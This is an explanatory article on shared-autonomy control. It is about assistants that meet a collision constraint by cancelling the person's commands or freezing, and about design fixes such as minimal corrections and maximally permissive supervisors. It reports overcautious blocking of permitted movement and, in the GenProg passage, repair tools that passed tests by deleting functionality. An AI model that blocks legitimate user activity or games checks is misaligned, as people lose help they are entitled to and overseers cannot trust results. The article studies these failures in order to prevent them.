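# Trivial solutions in assistive control: how an assistant can satisfy a safety constraint by stopping the person, and how to prevent it

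## Shared control and the example of the stationary vehicle

In shared autonomy, a person and a machine jointly control one device, such as a car, a wheelchair or a robot arm. The machine's part is handled by an assistant, a program that reads the person's control inputs and adds its own. Suppose a designer gives the assistant in a car a single instruction, to avoid collisions. When the driver pushes forward, the assistant adds an equal and opposite input, so the car stays where it is. If the driver pushes harder, the assistant pushes back harder. This satisfies the instruction perfectly, since the car never drives into anything, but it also prevents the driver from going anywhere.

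The example comes from Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*. It takes up one sentence of their paper, where it explains why they did not train their own assistant on safety rules alone. Their notation makes the cancelling easy to see. They write the action that the vehicle executes as a sum,

$$a = a_h + a_r$$

where $a_h$ is the human's input and $a_r$ is the correction that the assistant adds. Both are short lists of numbers, one number for each control. Take a car with two controls, steering and drive, each running from −1 to 1. A driver who sends (0, 0.6) is asking for a moderate push straight ahead. An assistant that answers with (0, 0) leaves the driver in full control, and one that answers with (0, −0.2) slows the car down. The answer (0, −0.6) cancels the command altogether. In general, cancelling means

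$$a_r = -a_h, \quad \text{so that} \quad a = 0.$$

In Schaff and Walter's setup, the assistant receives the driver's input before choosing its own, so it can do this at every instant, whatever the driver does.

A zero command keeps a car still only if the car starts at rest on level ground, and a quadrotor with zero thrust falls. To hold a quadrotor in place, the assistant has to supply the hovering command $a_0$ and cancel the person's command $a_h$, which gives $a_r = a_0 - a_h$. As with the car, the person has no control, because the sum $a_h + a_r$ equals $a_0$ whatever they do.

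### Wheelchairs, robot arms and cars

Powered wheelchairs are the closest application to the example of the stationary vehicle. LUCI, a commercial accessory, adds radar, cameras and other sensors to a powered chair and connects them to the rider's joystick. *These brothers invented 'smart' motorized wheelchair tech to prevent collisions and injuries* (Catchpole, 2021) describes a demonstration at a conference in California. Jered Dean, LUCI's chief technology officer, drove a chair straight at the edge of the stage and kept pressing the joystick forward, but the chair stopped inches short of the drop. An ordinary chair, which weighs a few hundred pounds, would have gone over the edge and landed on top of him.

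In *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, Loke, Goh and colleagues explain that LUCI divides the joystick's range into eight zones and divides the chair's surroundings to match. Ten times a second, it computes the largest driving and turning commands it will pass on for each zone. In the notation above, the correction $a_r$ is zero while the rider's command stays under the limit and otherwise subtracts the excess. When the limit falls to zero, $a_r = -a_h$.

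The assistant at the edge of the stage and the assistant in the parked car perform the same subtraction, but the first prevents a serious injury, while the second stops the person from driving to the shops. To tell the two cases apart, one has to know what lay ahead of the vehicle and whether the person had a safe way to go on, because $a_h$ and $a_r$ alone don't distinguish them.

People with limited use of their hands can mount a robot arm on a wheelchair, but a joystick has far fewer axes than the arm has ways to move. *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* describes the usual workaround, which is to divide the arm's movements into modes. One mode moves the arm in a horizontal plane, another raises it and turns the wrist, and others control the wrist's orientation and the gripper. Users spend much of their time switching between modes,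 even on simple tasks. An assistant can take over some of these movements while the person directs the rest.

In cars, the assistant may share the steering with the driver. *Lateral Evasive Maneuver with Shared Control Algorithm* describes a simulator study in which drivers swerved to avoid a crash with gentle, intermediate or aggressive assistance. The aggressive setting led to the fewest accidents, but drivers preferred the intermediate setting or something milder, and they felt safest with the intermediate one.

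### Rewards, constraints and the constrained Markov decision process

Many designers now train assistants by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines the field's standard terms. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, which for the car means its position, its speed and whatever is near it. An *action* is what the controller does in that state. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each possible action. After every step the program receives a number called the *reward*, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over one run of the task. Designers usually reduce later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied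 by $\gamma^t$.

An *objective* is the quantity that the designer has the program maximize or minimize, most often a policy's average return. A *constraint* is a condition that the behaviour must meet. An objective ranks policies from worst to best, whereas a constraint only sorts them into those that pass and those that fail. A car that never sets off therefore satisfies a no-collision constraint just as well as one that reaches its destination without a collision.

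The standard way to combine the two is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which Kushwaha and colleagues credit to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It models a sequence of decisions in which a policy earns rewards and also runs up costs, with a limit on each kind of cost:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, c_i(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, m$$

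Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $r$ is the reward. Each $c_i$ is a cost, for example 1 at the moment of a collision and 0 otherwise, and $d_i$ is the designer's limit on that cost. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over many runs under the policy. The policies that stay within every limit form the feasible set, and the solution is the policy in that set with the highest average return.

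The limits apply to averages, so a policy can count as "safe" and still sometimes crash. Suppose a collision ends the run and counts as 1 toward a limit of 0.01, with no discounting. A policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred then satisfies the constraint. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that the guarantee is statistical and individual violations remain possible. Designers who cannot accept such violations use a stricter constraint that must hold at every step, such as a minimum distance between a car and the nearest obstacle. Learning under these hard constraints is difficult, and Kushwaha and colleagues note that designers often enforce them with a separate program that checks each action.

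In the textbook version of the problem, the reward defines the task. A delivery robot earns reward for delivering parcels and incurs cost for collisions, so a robot that never leaves the depot is perfectly safe but earns no reward. Designing an assistant is harder because the person chooses the task. To reward the assistant for helping the person reach their destination, the designer would have to know where the person is going.

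### Why designers leave the goal out

Schaff and Walter responded by giving the assistant only *goal-agnostic* constraints, which do not depend on the person's goal. In their example, a driver has to obey traffic laws and keep clear of pedestrians and other cars whatever the destination, so a designer can write those rules once and use them for every trip.

Often the assistant has no access to the person's goal. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, observe that the goal is internal to the user and not easy to deduce in most real environments. A program can try to infer it from the person's movements, but Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, warn that a confident guess may be possible only once the person has nearly reached the goal, when there is little left to help with.

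People also change their minds about where they want to go. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020) tests this with a robot arm and several coffee cups. Its simulated users steer towards one cup for a set number of steps and then decide that they want another. With one version of the assistant, the longer they had headed for the first cup, the less able they were to get away from it. Once the robot's confidence in the goal was high, the joystick controlled only how the arm approached that cup and could not send it to a different one. Changing the training to reward the system for preserving the person's ability to alter the goal fixed the problem in these simulations. Drivers change plans too, for example when they see a free parking space, but an assistant that doesn't estimate the destination has no earlier estimate to revise.

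A robot that picks from a list of goals can never pick one that is missing from it, and the full set of things a person might want is potentially infinite. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, give the example of a person in a kitchen whose robot arm has just picked up a sponge. The person will probably wipe a plate with it, but could also put it in the microwave. Wrong guesses are a problem even when the system uses a modern vision-language model, which interprets camera images and text together. In a study with 12 participants, Fu and colleagues compared their own method with CASPER, which uses such a model to guess the task and then carries it out by itself. CASPER often guessed wrong, and users had to keep overriding it until it guessed right.

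Fu and colleagues still use goals in their system. A language model proposes new goals as the task goes on, and the system returns full control to the person when their movements match none of them. Of the 12 participants, 11 preferred this system. The case for ignoring the goal is therefore somewhat weaker in 2026 than in 2020, at least for household tasks on a tabletop. Fu and colleagues also point out that a method that ignores the goal and corrects one action at a time can improve how a person carries out a movement, but cannot plan the next several steps of a task it has not identified.

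The older reasoning still holds up well for wheelchairs. Riders steer with joysticks, switches in a headrest, or a tube they sip and puff on, and these produce very different patterns of input. Loke and colleagues argue that assumptions about a rider's goals, or about how consistently the rider drives, may not hold from one task, day or interface to the next. They built their assistant to intervene only when a command would break a safety limit and otherwise pass the rider's input through unchanged.

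Leaving out the goal also simplifies the mathematics. If the right action depends on a goal that the assistant cannot observe, the problem is a *partially observable* decision process, in which part of the state is hidden and the program must estimate it. Once the rules no longer depend on the goal, Schaff and Walter treat the problem as an ordinary constrained Markov decision process. This simplification is not quite exact, since the person's next input still depends on where they are heading, but the assistant can now tell whether it is keeping the rules without working out the destination.

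### The lesson that Schaff and Walter drew

Under this division of labour, the person decides where to go and the assistant enforces the rules. The division fails because a stationary car also satisfies rules that hold for every destination, and an assistant with control over the sum $a_h + a_r$ can stop the car on any journey. Schaff and Walter call this a trivial solution. The term covers behaviour that meets a constraint by preventing the activity the constraint should make safe, although a useful safe alternative exists. Stopping the wheelchair at the edge of the stage was not a trivial solution, because the rider had no safe way to continue forward.

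They concluded that a constraint usually leaves many policies open and that "not all of them are desirable", so the designer has to add a way to choose among them. They added a preference for the smallest corrections that still satisfy the constraints. With this preference, their assistant raised the success rates of people flying simulated spacecraft and drones.

Many researchers now work on some version of this choice. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues review the field in *Shared Control/Autonomy* (preprint 2025; *The International Journal of Robotics Research*, 2026). They trace the term "shared control" to work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. The term "shared autonomy" appeared about twenty years later, and they treat the two as interchangeable. They sorted 195 papers published between 2020 and 2024 in three leading robotics venues. Assistive robots were the most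 common application, with 49 papers. Optimisation was the most common technique, with 41, and much of the collision-avoidance work in that group is designed to preserve as much of the person's input as possible. Another 22 papers used methods that infer the person's intent or goal, and 20 used reinforcement learning, eight of them from 2024.

The review lists how to balance safety against progress as an open problem. It focuses mainly on robots that learn while they share control, where overly restrictive safety measures can stop the robot from adapting to its user. The evidence from users is also limited. In 41 of the 195 papers, the evaluation had fewer than two participants, and the median among the rest was 10. Researchers commonly measure success rate and completion time. Either would reveal an assistant that never lets the vehicle move, whereas a count of collisions would not. An assistant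 that stops a little too often is harder to detect. Most of the experiments lasted less than an hour, which is too short to find out whether someone would give up on a wheelchair that kept stopping in doorways.

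## Why a safety constraint alone permits standing still

A rule against collisions does not rank the policies that obey it, so if the designer adds no reward, an optimiser that returns a parked car has solved the problem correctly. When policies tie, the result depends on how the program searches, and standing still is easy to find. The assistant that Schaff and Walter describe can do it by cancelling every command, without learning anything about the road. A policy that drives safely has to handle junctions, pedestrians and other cars, and a program that learns by trial and error will probably crash many times before it finds one.

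### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists met the same gap when they tried to prove that programs work. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) covers programs whose processes run at the same time and share data. Proving such a program correct involves two kinds of property. A *safety* property states that something will not happen, and a *liveness* property states that something must happen. Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

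In Lamport's main example, a producer puts messages into a buffer with room for $b$ messages, and a consumer takes them out. Lamport proves that the number of messages in the buffer, $n$, always satisfies $0 \le n \le b$, so the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one. Two processes that never did anything would also satisfy this condition, because $n$ would stay at 0. In the safety proof, Lamport even allows runs in which one process takes every step and the other never gets a turn, but a liveness proof has to exclude those runs.

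Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave liveness a formal definition and set it beside one for safety. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and if the program stops, they repeat its last state forever. A car that never leaves its parking space is therefore the run $s_0 s_0 s_0 \dots$ A property $P$ is a set of runs. It is a safety property if every run outside $P$ goes wrong at some identifiable point and nothing afterwards can repair it:

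$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \beta : \; \sigma_i \beta \notin P$$

Here $\sigma$ is a run, $\sigma_i$ is its first $i$ states, and $\beta$ is any way of continuing. A collision at step 40 breaks the no-collision rule whatever the car does from step 41 onwards. In a liveness property, by contrast, every finite beginning $\alpha$ has some continuation that satisfies $P$:

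$$\forall \alpha \;\, \exists \beta : \; \alpha\beta \in P$$

"The car eventually reaches the shops" is a liveness property, since a car that has stood still for a week could still set off.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "reach the shops without a collision on the way" splits into "no collision before arrival" and "arrival eventually happens". A designer who writes down only the rule against collisions has left out the requirement to arrive. If the rule only forbids certain states and the car starts outside them, the run $s_0 s_0 s_0 \dots$, in which the car stays in its starting state, satisfies the rule.

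Some safety properties do exclude standing still. Alpern and Schneider mention the property that a variable $x$ takes a different value in any two successive states, which they think should count as safety. If $x$ is the car's position, this property forbids the car from stopping. A more practical example is a deadline, such as "The car arrives within thirty minutes." This is a safety property under the formal definition because if the car hasn't arrived after thirty minutes, nothing that happens later can undo the failure. Without a deadline, no test of finite length can show that a car has violated the requirement to arrive, so engineers who want to test for needless stopping have to choose a time limit.

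"Eventually arrives" is also the wrong requirement for an assistant, since the driver may not want to go anywhere. A better model is what Alpern and Schneider call a *leads-to* property, in which every event of one type is eventually followed by an event of another. A designer could require that whenever the driver pushes forward and the road ahead is clear, the car eventually moves forward. Like the rule against collisions, this requirement doesn't refer to the driver's destination. However, the designer has to define "clear", and a car that crept forward an inch would satisfy the requirement.

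### Three causes of a stationary vehicle

Three different mistakes in the specification can leave a car parked, and each needs a different fix. Suppose the car can either stay where it is, with no risk of collision, or drive to the shops, with a collision risk of 0.001.

If the designer sets only a limit of 0.01 on the risk, standing still and driving are both allowed, and neither is preferred. Any reward for arriving, however small, makes driving the better choice.

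The designer might instead tell the program to make collisions as rare as possible. This turns a tie into a preference for staying parked, because a collision risk of 0 is better than 0.001. A tiny reward for arriving may then be too small. If a collision subtracts 1 from the score, the reward has to exceed about 0.001 before driving scores higher. Penalties for fuel use or jerky movement can also favor staying parked, since a parked car incurs neither.

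With a limit of 0.0005 on the risk, staying parked is the only allowed choice. No reward, however large, will change this, because a reward can only rank the policies that the constraint allows. The designer has to relax the limit, find a safer route, or check whether 0.001 is a good estimate of the journey's risk. If the true risk is 0.0001, the program is ruling out a journey that meets the limit.

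Automated program repair shows what a search can return when nothing ranks the allowed solutions. A repair tool takes a program that fails at least one of a set of tests and changes the code until the program passes them all. One such tool, GenProg, had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined its patches and found that it had correctly fixed only 2. For 37 of the 55, none of the reported patches even gave the right output on the tests. Some of the test scripts checked only whether the program exited without an error code.

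Most of the patches that did produce the right output on the tests had removed something from the program. Of 110 such patches from GenProg, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as cutting a block of code or making a function return early. The figures for two related tools, RSRepair and AE, were 37 of 44 and 22 of 27. Some of these patches removed features that users wanted, and others introduced security vulnerabilities. To see how much the tools' more elaborate searches had contributed, Qi and colleagues built a tool called Kali that could only remove functionality. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects, and 3 of them were correct, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

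GenProg scored each candidate by the number of tests it passed. Most of the faulty programs failed only one test, so the unrepaired program scored just one point less than a complete repair, and the score gave the search almost no guidance. Qi and colleagues then made the constraint stricter by correcting the test scripts and adding tests that exposed the wrong patches. When they reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly, it produced no patches. The new tests excluded the wrong patches, but few correct ones were within the range of changes that GenProg could make. Another tool, Prophet, learned from programmers' past fixes to rank candidates by how likely they were to be correct, and it fixed 14 defects from the same set. Prophet also searched a larger range of changes, so the ranking may not fully explain its better results.

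### The freezing robot problem

Robots in crowds often stop because their planners judge every path forward unsafe. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the *freezing robot problem*. It occurs once a crowd becomes complex enough, and the robot then stays where it is or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, even though a usable path typically exists.

Trautman and Krause argue that improving the forecasts or capping their uncertainty doesn't address the main reason a robot stops among pedestrians. Many researchers had blamed uncertainty because a planner that forecasts each pedestrian separately has to allow for a wider range of positions the further ahead it looks, and after a few seconds these ranges can cover the whole floor.

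Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, gives the argument in full. The planner looks for the robot path $f_R$ with the lowest expected cost:

$$J(f_R) = \int c(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n)\; p(f_1, \dots, f_n \mid z)\; df_1 \cdots df_n$$

The paths of the $n$ pedestrians are $f_1, \dots, f_n$, and $p$ is the forecast of those paths given the observations $z$. The cost $c$ combines the length of the robot's path with penalties for collisions. If the forecast is perfect, the integral reduces to the cost of $f_R$ given the paths the pedestrians will actually take, and the robot has to fit its own path into the space they leave free. In a room of fixed size, that space shrinks as $n$ grows, so the minimum cost rises. Uncertainty raises it further by spreading each pedestrian's predicted position over more of the floor, but even without uncertainty the robot freezes if the crowd is dense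 enough.

Trautman treats collisions as penalties in a cost function, so the robot stops because the penalty for moving is too high. A hard limit on collision risk would instead leave the planner with no allowed path forward.

The mistake lies in forecasting the pedestrians as if the robot were not there. When a row of people walks shoulder to shoulder towards a robot, a forecast of this kind shows no gap, but people usually make room for one another. Trautman and Krause therefore forecast the robot and the pedestrians together. Their program samples many combinations of paths, one path for each person and one for the robot, and weights each combination according to how much room everyone has. In the version that Trautman describes, each pair contributes the following factor at each time step:

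$$1 - \alpha \exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

The distance between the two is $d$, the width of the safety margin is $h$, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0.9 and 0.99. If any two paths come very close, the factor drops almost to zero and the combination becomes very unlikely. The robot takes the first step of its path in the most probable combination, then repeats the calculation with new observations. Trautman considered assuming that everyone would give way to the robot but rejected this because it would make the robot aggressive and potentially dangerous.

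Trautman and Krause tested the method on recorded video of pedestrians entering and leaving a building. It did about as well as the real pedestrians or better, while a method that only reduced the uncertainty was highly overcautious. Trautman's thesis reports ten runs on video from above a doorway at ETH Zurich. In each run, the planners had the same start and destination as a real person who walked through the crowd. The average path was 378 pixels for the real pedestrians, 370 for the cooperative planner, and 403 for a planner that expected no cooperation. The noncooperative planner usually went around the crowd rather than stopping. In two runs, it still came unsafely close to someone, at less than 13 pixels, which is roughly the width of a person's shoulders. The cooperative planner did so in one run.

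The people in the video had made room for a real pedestrian and could not react to either planner. Trautman therefore put a robot in a dining hall at Caltech during the lunchtime rush and collected 488 runs. At densities near one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. The noncooperative planner behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one. In one case, a robot that did not expect people to cooperate hit a wall while trying to get out of their way.

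A robot can also lose much of its usefulness before it stops completely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one experiment in which performance was three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot did not stop completely until the density reached 0.55. It also gives the example of a self-driving car that creeps across an intersection.

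### When a stop is trivial

A stop is trivial if the vehicle could have done something else that was safe by the same standard and served the person better. For example, stopping beside an open lane is trivial when the driver wants to get past, but stopping in front of a wall while the driver pushes forward is not, because going on would mean a crash.

The comparison has to cover whole courses of action, because a short stop is often part of the best one. A car serves its driver well if it waits for a pedestrian to cross and then drives on, but it fails if it is still stopped a minute after the pedestrian has gone, with the road clear and the driver trying to move forward.

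Whether an alternative was safe depends on what would actually have happened. A robot in a crowded dining hall may calculate that every path leads to a collision, but if people would have stepped aside, stopping was still a trivial solution. The error is then in the forecast, not in the planner's choice, so an engineer who looks only at the robot's own records will find no safe alternative. Trautman's comparison with real pedestrians avoids this problem because a person who walked through the crowd is good evidence that there was a way through.

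Deciding what would have served the person better can be harder. Suppose a driver faces a wall with an open lane to the left and pushes forward. A driver who wants to park by the wall needs the car to stop, while one who wants to get past it needs help steering around it, and both may send the same command. An assistant that doesn't know the goal can apply the test with confidence only when all the plausible goals call for the same action, as they do when a driver pushes forward on an open road.

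Standing still is not always safe, either. An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, and other traffic may hit a car that stops in a motorway lane. Zobel (2011), in *The way of the Droid is near*, reports Trautman's observation that passers-by in the Caltech dining hall generally ignored a small robot while it moved with purpose, but started to harass it when it paused. Sometimes a crowd gathered and the robot could not start moving again.

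In these settings, the safety constraint may rule out stopping on the spot, but other trivial solutions remain. An assistant in an aeroplane could circle over the airfield until the fuel ran low, and one in a car could pull onto the hard shoulder and stay there. Such a solution exists whenever the assistant can keep the vehicle safe for the whole trip while ignoring everything the person does.

### Supervisors that forbid no more than they must

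The theory of *supervisory control* provides a systematic way to exclude a controller that forbids everything. It deals with systems that move between distinct states through events, such as a factory machine that starts a job, finishes it or breaks down. A *supervisor* watches the events and can disable some of them, but it cannot make any event happen. An assistant that can only block a person's commands has the same limitation.

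Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), reduced the search for a supervisor to a search for the largest set of event sequences that is both legal and enforceable. Their later survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), explains the requirements. Some events are *uncontrollable*, such as a machine breaking down. A set of sequences $K$ is *controllable* if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it:

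$$\overline{K}\,\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq \overline{K}$$

Here $L$ contains every sequence the system can produce, $\overline{K}$ contains every beginning of a sequence in $K$, and $\Sigma_u$ is the set of uncontrollable events.

The designer also marks the states in which a task is complete. A supervised system is *nonblocking* if it can reach a marked state from every state it can enter. A *maximally permissive* supervisor disables an event only when it has to. Ramadge and Wonham show that any union of controllable sets is also controllable, so there is a single largest controllable set of legal behaviours.

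An example with four states shows what each requirement excludes. A driver starts at *home* and wants to reach the *shop*, which the designer marks as complete. The other two states are a *junction* and a *collision*.

| Event | From | To | Can the assistant disable it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the side street | home | shop | yes |
| Take the park road | home | shop | yes |
| Take the main road | home | junction | yes |
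| Drive on | junction | shop | yes |
| Another car pulls out and hits the driver | junction | collision | no |

The assistant can open or close each of the three roads, which gives eight combinations. The four that leave the main road open are unsafe, because the assistant can do nothing about the other car once the driver reaches the junction. The four safe combinations open both small roads, only the side street, only the park road, or no road.

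A rule against collisions accepts all four combinations, including the one that closes every road and keeps the driver at home. The nonblocking requirement excludes that one because the driver could never reach the shop. Two of the remaining three close a small road unnecessarily. The maximally permissive supervisor opens both small roads and closes only the main one.

If the assistant could prevent the collision by braking, the main road could stay open as well. If it could not, and the main road were the only road, no supervisor could be safe and still let the driver reach the shop. The calculation would return an empty set, and the designer would know that the assistant was keeping the driver at home because of the road layout.

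The result also depends on which states the designer marks. Drivers sometimes decide to stay home, so the designer could reasonably mark home as complete too. Closing every road is then nonblocking, because the driver is already in a marked state. Only the requirement to forbid nothing unnecessarily rules out closing every road.

The same thing happens in Ramadge and Wonham's own example, in which a cat and a mouse move through a maze of five rooms. They must never be in the same room, and each must always be able to return to the room where it started. A supervisor that keeps every door it controls shut meets both conditions, since neither animal goes anywhere. Ramadge and Wonham rule this out by requiring the greatest possible freedom of movement. In their solution, either animal may leave first. If the cat leaves, the supervisor shuts the mouse in its room and lets the cat roam the rest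 of the maze. If the mouse leaves, the cat must stay in its room, and the mouse may enter only rooms from which it can get back.

The nonblocking requirement is still useful when the supervisor has to allow as much as possible. Suppose another road led from home into a dead end with no room to turn round. A driver who took it would be safe but would never reach the shop. The nonblocking requirement would make the supervisor close this road, which it would leave open if it only had to prevent collisions.

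Nonblocking is weaker than a guarantee that the task gets done. It ensures that the driver can still get to the shop, but the driver has to go there. For an assistant this is an advantage, because the driver remains free to stay at home.

The method needs a list of states and events, and Ramadge and Wonham note that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components in the system. Cars and robots also have continuous positions and speeds, which a designer would first have to divide into a finite number of states. If the designer lists every step that a pedestrian could conceivably take as an uncontrollable event, the supervisor has to close every path through a dense crowd, and the robot needlessly freezes again. Continuous controls are also hard to fit into the method, because an assistant can alter a steering command by any amount instead of only allowing or forbidding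 it. For such controls, Schaff and Walter's preference for small corrections is a rough counterpart of maximal permissiveness.

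## Penalising the size of the assistant's corrections

Schaff and Walter turn this preference for small corrections into the assistant's objective. They first split the reward into two parts,

$$R(s, g, a) = R_{\text{general}}(s, a) + R_g(s, a)$$

where $g$ is the person's goal. $R_{\text{general}}$ covers the goal-agnostic rules, and $R_g$ rewards reaching the goal. They drop $R_g$, but maximising $R_{\text{general}}$ alone would bring back the parked car. They therefore set a minimum return from $R_{\text{general}}$ and have the assistant reach it with the smallest corrections it can:

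$$\min_{\pi_r} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\|a_r\|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi_r) > d, \qquad J(\pi_r) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_{\text{general}}(s_t,\, a_h^t + a_r^t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the assistant's policy, $\|a_r\|$ is the size of its correction, and $d$ is a threshold that the designer chooses.

In the usual constrained Markov decision process, the objective comes from a task and the constraints come from safety requirements. This version has no task, and its objective instead penalises every departure from the person's commands. An assistant that holds the car still now incurs a penalty of $\|a_h\|$ at every step while the driver tries to move it. If the driver would have kept the return above $d$ without help, the only optimal policy is to add nothing.

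### How the assistant learns

To train the assistant, Schaff and Walter fold the constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a price on missing the threshold:

$$\min_{\pi_r} \; \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \Big\{ \mathbb{E}\big[\|a_r\|\big] + \lambda\,\big(d - J(\pi_r)\big) \Big\}$$

When the return is below $d$, the last bracket is positive, and a higher $\lambda$ increases the penalty for the shortfall. When the return exceeds $d$, the best $\lambda$ is zero, so only the size of the corrections is penalised.

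The training program adjusts the policy and the price in turn. It runs a pilot and the assistant together for a batch of steps and records the corrections and rewards. It then changes the policy slightly to lower

$$L_\theta = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\|a_r\|\big] + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\, L_{\text{PPO}}$$

and changes $\lambda$ slightly to raise

$$L_\lambda = \log(1 + e^{\lambda})\,\big(d - J\big).$$

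$L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the loss from proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and lowering it improves the return. The logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive. The two weights in $L_\theta$ sum to 1. They are equal at $\lambda = 1$, while at $\lambda = 9$ the size of the corrections has a weight of 0.1 and the return has a weight of 0.9.

If the vehicle keeps crashing, $\lambda$ rises and the program works mainly on safety. Once the return exceeds $d$, $\lambda$ falls and the program shrinks the corrections until the return is back near $d$. A trained assistant should therefore help about as little as the threshold allows.

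A poor choice of $d$ can again lead the assistant to keep the car parked. If the designer sets $d$ so high that no policy reaches it, $\lambda$ keeps rising and the weight $1/(1+\lambda)$ shrinks towards zero. The assistant then just maximises $R_{\text{general}}$, the objective that Schaff and Walter wanted to avoid. A threshold that only a nearly stationary vehicle can reach has much the same effect. Such a threshold resembles the limit of 0.0005 on the risk of driving to the shops, which left staying parked as the only allowed choice.

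### Pilots copied from novices

Training took 100 million steps. A run of Lunar Lander, one of the games used, lasts at most 1,000 steps, so this amounts to at least 100,000 runs. No volunteer could fly that many, so Schaff and Walter used *surrogate pilots*, simulated people who send commands while the assistant learns.

Reinforcement-learning researchers had often made surrogates by training an expert program and then handicapping it. Schaff and Walter wanted surrogates with more varied and more human habits. They recorded 100 episodes from 9 people playing Lunar Lander and 30 episodes from 14 people flying a simulated drone. They then made a copy of each participant by behavioural cloning, in which a neural network learns to predict what the person would do in each situation. During training, the program switched from one copy to another at random, about once every 1,000 steps.

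The volunteers were novices, and their copies made similar mistakes. Flying alone, the copies landed at the right place in only 0.3% of Lunar Lander episodes and reached the target in only 1.8% of drone episodes. Schaff and Walter nevertheless found that training on them made the assistant much more robust than training on an expert or a handicapped expert.

### When a stop is the smallest correction

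A penalty on the size of corrections still favours stopping the person if every safe way forward needs a larger correction than stopping does. How often this happens depends on how the designer measures size. The following example is invented and does not come from Schaff and Walter.

Suppose a person commands a velocity of (1, 0), which means straight ahead at speed 1. The only safe way past an obstacle lies at an angle $\theta$ to one side. The vehicle can go that way at any speed $s$, including zero, so the safe velocities are $s(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. If the designer measures a correction by its straight-line length, then

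$$\|a_r\|^2 = (1 - s\cos\theta)^2 + (s\sin\theta)^2 = 1 - 2s\cos\theta + s^2.$$

The correction is smallest at $s = \cos\theta$, where its length is $\sin\theta$ and the assistant both steers the vehicle and slows it down. A full stop requires a correction of length 1, so steering requires a smaller correction until the angle reaches 90°. Near that limit, though, the vehicle barely moves.

The designer could instead add up the absolute changes to the two numbers. As long as $s\cos\theta \le 1$, the cost is

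$$(1 - s\cos\theta) + s\sin\theta = 1 + s(\sin\theta - \cos\theta).$$

Above 45°, $\sin\theta$ is larger than $\cos\theta$, so any movement adds to the cost and the cheapest answer is to stop.

| Angle of the safe path | Straight-line distance: speed | Cost | Sum of absolute changes: speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0 | 1 |

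Two designers can both ask for the smallest safe correction and get different results if they measure its size differently. At 60°, the vehicle whose designer uses straight-line length, the usual meaning of $\|a_r\|$, gets round the obstacle at half speed, while the other designer's vehicle never moves.

With a car's controls, stopping can require a smaller correction than steering under either measure. The driver from the first section sends (0, 0.6), a moderate push straight ahead with no steering, but a parked van is in the way, and getting round it takes a steering input of 0.8. The correction (0.8, 0) has size 0.8 and takes the car past the van, whereas (0, −0.6) has size 0.6 and stops the car. If the driver pushes more gently and sends (0, 0.2), the steering correction is still 0.8, but the stopping correction is only 0.2. Gentle inputs therefore take only small corrections to cancel,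 which is a bad property in a device for people with weak hands, whose inputs may be small even when they badly want to move.

Schaff and Walter average the size of the corrections over whole runs, which makes a permanent stop less attractive. In the velocity example with a 60° swerve, passing the obstacle at full speed incurs a penalty of 1 per step, the same as standing still. If the manoeuvre takes 10 steps, the swerve's total penalty is 10. Standing still for 100 steps while the person keeps pushing incurs a penalty of 100. A safety filter minimises the correction at each step separately, so it doesn't account for this difference. Schaff and Walter's training may not fully account for it either. If the program treats the size term as an ordinary penalty on the corrections in the current batch, it gives a swerve no credit for making later corrections unnecessary.

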